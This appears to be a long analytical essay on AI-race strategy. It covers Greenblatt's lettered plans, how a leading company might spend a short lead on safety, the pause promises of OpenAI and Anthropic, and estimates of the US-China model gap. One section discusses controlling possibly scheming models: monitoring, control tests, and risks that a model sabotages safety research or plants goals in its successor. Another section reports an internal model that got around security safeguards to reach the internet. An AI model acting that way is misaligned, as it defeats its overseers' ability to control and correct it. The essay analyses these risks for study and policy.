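Greenblatt later contributed to AI 2040, which defines the lettered plans slightly differently. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the 2026 version of Plan B includes sabotaging China's AI projects, and a new Plan S would shut down frontier development.

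The one- to two-year leads that Aschenbrenner and Amodei hoped for would allow Plan B. But Chhabra's estimate of the actual American lead in July 2026, six to nine months, is only enough for Plan C, even if the government made all American companies slow down together. Kokotajlo describes this national version of Plan C in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* and says regulation could slow American AI by only a few months before China overtook it.

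After weighing how likely each situation is, Greenblatt concludes that safety efforts should mainly target Plans C and D. Both depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

### How a developer would use a few months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, describe Plan C in more detail in the alignment roadmap, a 2026 supplement to AI 2040. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. It assumes a careful company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to slow down for several months.

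*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal plan for an imaginary company called Magma, focuses on what to do before that slowdown. Until AI makes research on AI software about three times faster, Magma would improve its models almost as fast as it could, giving up less than 5% of its speed for safety. The reasoning is that AI probably can't cause an extreme catastrophe before then, and that rivals wouldn't slow down just because Magma did. Staying near the frontier would also give Magma better AI researchers, more money and more influence.

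Magma would spend most of its safety budget on preparation. It would warn people about the risks, work out how to get reliable safety research from AI, and develop security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models. However, until the slowdown, a company following this advice looks much like one that never intends to slow down.

In the roadmap, the pause begins when models are capable enough to do all AI research, including safety research, if people could trust them. Pausing earlier would use up the lead when, as Stein-Perlman argues, each month is worth less. If the company made its models much more capable before pausing, it might lose control of them. Greenblatt and Larsen would spend most of the lead at this point and save some for after the handover.

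During the pause, the company has to get useful work from models that may be scheming (pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals). It therefore restricts and monitors them, and tests whether a model trying to do harm could get past these safeguards. This is easier than testing for alignment, because researchers only need to know what the model can do, not what its goals are. The greatest concern in the roadmap is that a model will secretly give its successor harmful goals. The second is that a model will sabotage safety research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

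The company also needs a way to prevent scheming. It can't rely on ordinary tests, since a scheming model would try to pass them. Researchers would instead deliberately create models with similar faults, test remedies on them, and hope that the remedies also work on models that really scheme. Greenblatt and Larsen place most of their hope for avoiding scheming in this method, but they consider it harder and less well understood than control.

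If researchers can rule out scheming, behavioural tests become much more informative. It is hardest to test whether a model does good research on questions without easily checked answers, which include many in AI safety. Researchers could use problems whose solutions experts have found but not published, or remove an idea from a model's knowledge and see whether the model rediscovers it. The company would train on some tests and hold others back to check that the improvement carries over.

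It would then let the AIs do nearly all the work of building their successors and make the strategic decisions too. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* requires that the AIs first be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold them accountable, and at least as capable at everything that matters for safety, including good judgment. They only need to finish the job as well as people would have, which doesn't require superintelligence.

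How much a pause achieves depends on how much of the work people still have to do or check. Suppose people must do a share h of the research, and AIs do the rest s times as fast as people could. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Take a company that is six months ahead, pauses for five of them and keeps one in reserve. If its AIs work ten times as fast as people, the pause is worth the following amounts of ordinary research:

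| Share of the work that people must do | Overall speedup | Value of a five-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 9 months |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 18 months |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 26 months |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why faster AI doesn't help much if people have to check a lot of its work. If people still had to do 20% of the research, even infinitely fast AIs would speed it up only fivefold. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the main limit at this stage, which is one reason they wouldn't build more capable models before the handover.

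### What a few months would leave undone

The company would hand over control without being confident that its AIs were safe. Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, even though they recommend the plan for a company with so little time. They would sometimes accept a substantial risk from the company's own AI because they expect less careful rivals to be more dangerous.

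Nobody would have worked out how to align superintelligence either, so the AIs would have to do that after the handover. AI 2040's Plan A allows about ten years for this research, using AIs at roughly the level of the best human experts. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander hopes that these AIs could replace today's systems with more mathematical ones that people can prove things about. People would also have time to debate what values AI should have and how far it should obey governments. A company with a few months could do very little of this.

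The rivals would still be close behind. If the company had found a way to align AI that added little expense or delay, it could share the method with them. If the method made AI much more expensive or slower to build, rivals who were racing hard probably wouldn't use it. The company's AIs would then have to stay ahead of them, persuade governments to stop them, or sabotage them. The roadmap also lists the company taking over the world as a way to stop its competitors, but *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* counts a takeover by people among the disasters Magma should prevent.

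A company that didn't trust its AIs enough for a handover could let its rivals overtake it, which Greenblatt calls "self-immolation". The company could then put all its resources into safety, offer the results to whoever was ahead, and show governments that its warnings were sincere. But the new leader might ignore the results, and Greenblatt and Larsen think most chief executives would refuse to fall behind.

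They also consider copying human minds into computers, so that people could think as fast as AI and wouldn't need to trust its judgment. They guess, very uncertainly, that this would take three to five years with a huge effort and powerful AI, which makes it almost hopeless in Plan C.

The company may do better to use some of its lead time to gain more time. It could have its AIs develop ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations that convince governments of the danger. If this worked, Plan C could turn into Plan B or even Plan A.

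### How long alignment might take

Most people who have estimated how long alignment would take think it needs more than a few months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem, suggested in the 2010s that a careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer than one that cut every corner, whichever was less. If the careless project took two years, the careful one would take at least three. Only a company at the very top of Plan C's range could spend that extra year.

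Before he published his ladder of plans, Greenblatt wrote that he would like more than three years between the first AIs that can replace human researchers and the point where competition forces anyone to build much smarter ones. He imagined five to ten years for the whole dangerous period. Trusted AIs would use the three years to work out what to do next, which might include finding ways to delay further. Plan B provides three years at most, so only Plan A meets this standard.

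In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says alignment will obviously take more than three months, and probably more than a year. He gives several reasons:

- A misaligned AI may hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't quickly test a fix and see whether it worked.
- There may be several major changes in how AI works on the way to superintelligence, and developers may have to stop and start again more than once.
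- Some safety measures may make training itself slower.

In the good ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only about three months. Kokotajlo's comments in the interview suggest that it was very lucky.

He isn't sure that even ten years would be enough for human researchers working alone. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking 100 times as fast, could solve the problem in a few years. So most of the available time might go into making the first AI researchers trustworthy.

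All these estimates are guesses, because nobody has aligned an AI of this kind. If they are roughly right, Plan C can succeed only if alignment is easier than these researchers expect or the company gets more time.

### How far to trust the risk figures

Greenblatt's figures are judgments, since there have been no AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate. thezvi notes that Greenblatt ranked second out of 413 entries in forecasting AI in 2025. That ranking is a good reason to take his views on AI progress seriously, but it doesn't show whether he can predict takeovers.

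By July 2026, Greenblatt's estimate of the risk under Plan A had risen from 7% to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D was still about 45%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore reduce the risk by 58%, instead of the 84% implied by his earlier estimate. The original 7% seems to hold only if governments carry out Plan A almost perfectly. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at around 15%.

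Comparing the plans also can't show how much a longer lead reduces the risk, because they differ in more than time. The risk falls by 30 percentage points between Plans E and D, with little or no extra lead. The main difference is that under Plan D, a small team inside the company is trying to make AI safe. In the original figures, the risk falls by another 38 points between Plans D and A. Plan A adds about ten years of lead, but it also brings much more investment and removes most of the pressure to race.

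It is also possible that governments would agree to Plan A only after alarming evidence that alignment was difficult. Plan A would then tend to happen in the more dangerous worlds, so its average risk would make the extra time look less useful than it was.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a comment quoted in thezvi's post, he says people working with AIs on alignment are likely to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the correct answer is probably to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people probably wouldn't listen. If he is right, ten years of research would reduce the risk much less than Greenblatt expects, unless the research persuaded governments to shut development down, which Soares thinks it might.

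### The value of an extra month

The first months of a pause may be the most valuable, because the company can start with the easiest and most effective precautions. If Greenblatt's original 38-point drop in risk between Plans D and A were spread evenly over ten years, each month would reduce the risk by about 0.3 points, and six months by only about 2 points. His emphasis on Plan C makes more sense if he expects the early months to reduce risk by much more than that.

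But if Kokotajlo is right that developers may have to start again with a different design, the first few months might produce nothing they can use. A pause would then have to last some minimum time to help much. Time could also become more valuable once people trusted the AIs. In the formula above, h would fall to zero, and a month of research by AIs working ten times as fast would be worth ten ordinary months. That would explain why Greenblatt and Larsen want to save part of the lead for after the handover. If the company had trusted the wrong AIs, though, the saved time would help those AIs instead.

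The amount of lead that a month of slowdown uses up also varies. If China advanced mainly by stealing American models and methods, its speed during a pause (f in the formula for spending a lead) would be close to zero. Greenblatt and Larsen think an early slowdown would then use up almost none of the lead, and that American companies might do best to go only as fast as China could on its own.

Even with an agreement, delay eventually becomes more dangerous. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's biggest worry about going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. He notes that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Better chips and algorithms would also let smaller groups train dangerous AI, and the world would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which aligned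 AI might help prevent. He therefore wants to finish the work within a decade or two. A company following Plan C would have to finish within months, because its rivals would catch up long before these other dangers grew.

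## Company promises that depend on being ahead

Greenblatt's Plan C needs a leading company willing to slow down for a few months. Some companies have published promises about when they would slow down or give way to a rival. Many of these promises depend on the company's position in the race or on what its competitors do.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in 2018 in its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI worried that companies would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical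 trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

This promise applies when OpenAI is behind. If OpenAI kept it, the leader would have one fewer rival to worry about while it did safety work. In the formula for spending a lead, OpenAI's speed f would fall to zero. OpenAI once treated the clause as an important part of its design, and *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it, along with a cap on investors' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

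In December 2026 Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Anthropic forecasts that transformative AI could arrive in 2028, so it may already meet the two-year condition. But OpenAI's public models are about as good. If Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of success by the end of 2028, OpenAI probably does too, and OpenAI has no particular reason to think Anthropic will get there first. OpenAI would also have to decide for itself whether a direct competitor was careful enough to deserve its help. And the Charter commits OpenAI to staying on the "cutting edge" of AI capabilities, so it is less likely ever to fall clearly behind.

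It isn't clear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't mention stepping aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, takes this to mean that OpenAI has dropped the idea. That may be right, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, two months after Altman's post.

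### When Anthropic has promised to delay

Anthropic's promise now depends on the company being ahead of its rivals. It is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many people understood this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals did.

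Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. An appendix on competitors in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets two conditions for a delay by the leader. Anthropic must have developed a "highly capable" model, or be about to, and must have "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The delay would end early if Anthropic came to "no longer believe we have a significant lead".

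A different promise applies if rivals are close but careful. The table shows what Anthropic would have to do once it had a highly capable model.

| Who else has a highly capable model, or soon will | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead |
| Rivals who can all argue strongly that their risks are contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
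| Rivals, at least one of whom can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

The policy doesn't describe the last case, but it follows from the other two. It is also the most dangerous and probably the closest to the present. Anthropic does promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but it won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

The bar for "highly capable" is very high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the bar met if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally get a ninefold gain each year from extra compute and better algorithms together, they would need an 81-fold gain (9 ×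 9) in a year.

Anthropic may be getting closer to this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The estimate suggests that Anthropic could have a highly capable model fairly soon, and its promise to delay would then depend on whether any rival was close. It doesn't show that the company has crossed its threshold, which concerns progress in capabilities as a whole, compared with progress before AI helped much.

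Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances. After readers found the new policy unclear, it added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

Other clauses let a company relax its precautions if a competitor is careless. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that Anthropic's older policies had one too. In the first version, from 2023, it applied only to an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version was much broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

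Anthropic's old promise to pause was always conditional, because the company could relax its strict requirements if rivals didn't match them. In 2026 it switched to weaker requirements, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of the RSP, has a similar clause. OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks,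 criticised the clause.

The clause only gives OpenAI permission, so it doesn't require the company to do anything today. It applies whether or not the careless developer is ahead. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a follower could trigger the clause by publishing the weights of a dangerous enough model months after OpenAI reached the same level.

OpenAI has since made a stronger promise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard when going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. He doesn't make this depend on having a lead. But he says the Preparedness Framework already requires it, and OpenAI may adjust that framework's requirements.

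Google DeepMind has also tied its safeguards to those of its rivals. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one developer adopted them. The company's own decision to follow the framework might depend on whether other developers did something similar.

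### How far ahead the leading company is

Anthropic's promise to delay depends on Anthropic being ahead of everyone else, including other American companies. Its lead over OpenAI on Epoch AI's capability index changed quickly in the second half of 2026. The last column converts points into months at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's best public model | OpenAI's best public model | Gap in points | Gap in months |
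|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | 0.8 | Under 1 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 5 | About 4 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly the same | About 0 | About 0 |

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it appeared to be about four months ahead. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have built its model in eight days, so most of the work must have been done before Anthropic's release. If Anthropic had stopped work on 9 November because it believed it had four months to spare, it would have overestimated its lead by nearly four months.

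A company's position can also improve suddenly. In February 2025, a single release took Anthropic from about seven months behind the trend of the best models on this index to about one month behind. So the ranking on a given day depends a lot on who released a model most recently. The calendar lag in November, at most eight days, is probably a better guide to how close the two companies were than the five-point gap. But this is only one case, and some leads last longer. According to ABC News, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

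### What unreleased models hide

These scores cover only models that outsiders can test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones and have had trouble containing or controlling these models in tests. Mills doesn't say which company's internal models are better, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

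Suppose the two companies' public models are level, but Anthropic's best internal model is five months ahead of its public one and OpenAI's is two months ahead. Anthropic then has a real lead of three months. If the numbers are the other way round, Anthropic is three months behind. The public scores would be identical in both cases. (These figures are invented, since neither company publishes its own.)

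The companies have much the same problem judging each other's progress. Anthropic knows what its own internal models can do, but to meet its condition it would need clear evidence of what OpenAI's and Google's can do, and of what those companies will soon build. It might learn something from published research or from people who change jobs. But rivals guard this information closely, and Anthropic could misjudge their progress as badly as the CIA misjudged Soviet progress on the atomic bomb.

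Mills reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, the public comparisons would be of very little use for judging which one was ahead.

Outside evaluators might help measure a company's lead. Anthropic has begun giving some of them roughly the access its employees have, and if other companies did the same, the evaluators could in principle compare internal models. They now mostly look at one company's safety practices at a time. For example, METR could estimate how much faster Anthropic was moving than a year earlier, but that doesn't measure its lead over OpenAI. Companies would also have commercial reasons to stop evaluators from sharing results with a competitor.

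### Why the promise to delay may never apply

If no company is clearly ahead, Anthropic's promise to delay as the leader never takes effect. OpenAI's Charter has a similar weakness, because its promise to step aside applies only when another project is clearly closer to AGI. The two promises would work well together if there were an obvious leader. For example, if Anthropic were ahead, OpenAI would step aside and Anthropic would have a longer lead to spend on safety, provided Google and the Chinese companies were also far enough behind.

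Even a real lead might buy only a short delay, because Anthropic has promised to delay only while its lead is significant. It hasn't said how many months that means. If the company has a lead of L months, considers m months the smallest significant lead, and stops completely while its nearest rival works at a fraction f of normal speed, the promise lasts for:

T = (L − m) / f

If a company had a four-month lead and its promise required a lead of at least three months, the promise would expire after one month with a rival at full speed, or after two if the rival slowed to half speed. Greenblatt's Plan C allows two to nine months for safety work, so the promise could easily expire before the company had finished even a makeshift version of that work.

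Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions apply. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could force an expensive pause. The new policy does too, and it also gives the company a reason to judge that rivals are close behind. Outsiders would find that judgment hard to dispute, though it could often be honest, as it would have been in mid-November.

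In practice, companies have slowed down without a clear lead. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, although Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of its announcement.

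Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks, which Amodei calls substantial given how close the companies are. But its researchers could carry on with everything else. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, roughly what Anthropic would lose by working at 94% of its normal speed for six weeks. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect, but even if the true figure is a week, the company spent very little of whatever lead it had.

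### The companies' reasons and their critics

Anthropic says it changed its policy because of a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one of them paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on frontier models. On this view, an unconditional promise to pause could make the world less safe.

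Amodei argues that Anthropic can best raise industry standards from the frontier through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and other companies copy it, partly to avoid losing good staff. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies soon become much more interested in it. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

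Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses that concession to argue that Anthropic doesn't need to race for the lead if it can set an example from second or joint first place, and that racing pushes everyone else to hurry. He also considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think getting others to copy them is worth the added speed. This is a good argument against racing for first place. It is less convincing as an argument for a long pause, since a company that fell a year behind would probably have much less influence than one in second place.

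Williams and Freund, researchers at the governance institute GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but later came to favor it. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Pausing would also have hurt Anthropic's business, which would have made it a believable warning and might have pushed governments to act. Reporting that the risk is too high and deploying the model anyway wouldn't have the same effect. Eleven other companies have frameworks like Anthropic's, and some of them may use its change as an excuse to weaken their own.

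But they doubt that Anthropic would have kept the old promise. It could have paused and fallen behind, or used its escape clause and argued that its model added little to the existing danger. They think it is better for the company to be open about this, especially as it now has to publish regular risk reports on its models, including some internal ones. They also found that Anthropic hadn't weakened any of its existing safeguards.

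Every company near the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could make the collective action argument equally well about the others. If they all reason this way, none of them will pause for long, even if each is willing to pause along with the others. That is a reason for companies to slow down together, as some proposed in autumn 2026, or for a government to make them.

Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that Anthropic should, by its own logic, be campaigning harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, had said sufficient regulation didn't look likely. By November, Amodei was calling for a law blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. American companies would then have to meet the same standard whether they were ahead or behind, and nobody would need to work out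 which company had the best model in its data center.

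## How far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026

If a law slowed all American companies together, the only lead left to worry about would be America's lead over China. In 2026, estimates of that lead ranged from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Estimates from the broadest tests were mostly four to eight months, well short of the one to two years that Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted.

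### The main measurements

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, based on its capability index, the ECI. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and finds when the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was 14 months, just before a Chinese model first beat GPT-4 in May 2024, and the shortest was four months. These figures run to about the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

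Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average was three months in its previous analysis, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found in a May evaluation that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Its method is similar to Epoch AI's but simpler, with no separate slope for each test. It scores individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks, and gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The best American model in the evaluation, GPT-5.5, had at least 12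 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

The Chinese company Z.ai released a better model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. In cybersecurity it was similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was just over four months old.

Other organisations give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October and called that the lowest on record. But Stanford University had put the gap at 2.7% in March, so these figures can't all use the same scale.

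| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months or 8 points on average |
| Stanford University | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
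| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6% |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American model it matched | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the frontier on an estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | About 3% |

### How one model can be two, five or eight months behind

Epoch AI's eight-point gap between Chinese and American models should equal a lag of nearly seven months at the frontier's long-run rate of 14 points a year, but Epoch AI puts the lag at four months. Most of the difference comes from its rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

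Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times using random samples of the benchmark results. It uses a generous rule, counting an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag would be six months, close to the seven you would expect from the score gap.

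Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the counting rule matters. It scored 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159.

| Start counting when | Model and date | K2.6's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| The model it had just beaten came out | GPT-5 (150.0), 7 August 2025 | 8½ months |
| The frontier passed its score | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| The frontier became clearly better, allowing for uncertainty | Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), 5 February 2026 | 2½ months |

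The last row assumes that K2.6 passes the 5% test against every frontier model before Opus 4.6 but fails it against Opus 4.6 and every later one. CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro with GPT-5 counts time the same way as the first row, so part of CAISI's disagreement with Epoch AI is only about when to start counting.

The rest of the mismatch comes from sudden jumps at the frontier. When K2.6 came out, the best American model in Epoch AI's data was 6.1 points ahead, which is 5.3 months at the long-run rate and close to the five months in the table. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months at that rate, even though the calendar lag had grown by only three days.

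The forward-looking gap, which matters more for a pause, was longer. OpenAI's o3 stayed ahead of Chinese models for about nine months, until Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in late January 2026. GPT-5 stayed ahead for eight and a half months, until K2.6. These completed cases suggest that a leader would have somewhat more time than the four-month average implies, but less than a year.

### Public tests and private ones

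DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, partly because it used tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported.

| Test | Questions public? | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | Yes | 74% | 81% |
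| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, but a few outsiders may have seen them | 46% | 79% |

V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 on the well-known public tests and far behind on the private ones. A developer can cause this gap without cheating by training a model on many tasks that resemble the tests everyone reports. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and thinks their developers may tune them more heavily for the public ones. But such tuning can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro also did badly on the public hacking challenges.

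GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The model's mathematics scores were also 5% to 10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt supplied by Z.ai.

CAISI, a US agency, says it committed to its tests before it saw any results, which would have made it harder to choose tests that favour American models. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. Outsiders can't check PortBench, though, because its questions are secret. Interconnects warns that many of the people who shape the American debate about AI have incentives to make the best open models look weaker than they are. Chinese companies have the opposite incentive when they publish their own scores.

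### What a percentage hides

The best Chinese model in the June 2026 data scored 5.5% below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap of several months. Percentage gaps on the ECI are a poor measure of time. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, only 22% below the 162.5 that Fable 5 scored in June 2026, but more than three years of very fast progress separate the two models.

The index also has no natural zero, so percentage differences between its scores don't mean much, just as 20°C isn't "a third colder" than 30°C. Test scores have a zero, but they also have a maximum. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%, so no better American model could widen that gap. Including more easy tests in an average therefore makes the two countries look closer.

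Both kinds of measurement also leave out unreleased models. A forum post titled *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the lag at under two months, because Kimi K2.6 narrowly beat the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6 on one popular index. A commenter replied that Anthropic already had Mythos Preview internally in February, and thought this alone made the true gap about six months.

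### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and many people concluded that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's blind votes on front-end coding. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months. Fortune (2026) reports that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

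Moonshot published results on 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the tests covered vision or work as an agent, and that none covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the handling of very long texts. On these results K3 was a frontier model for coding, but it trailed Fable 5 overall, even on tests Moonshot chose.

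Independent results varied a lot by subject. K3 scored 1,679 on Arena for front-end code, against 1,631 for Fable 5, according to Counterpoint Research. If Arena's scores work like chess ratings, users would prefer K3's answer to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models managed to run any code they liked in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American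 models reached 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before.

scaling01 calculated K3's overall lag in several ways. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to work as an agent and short coding problems, and scaling01 thinks it measures everyday usefulness better than general capability.

| Scale | Method | K3's lag |
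|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Estimated ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Estimated ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 months |

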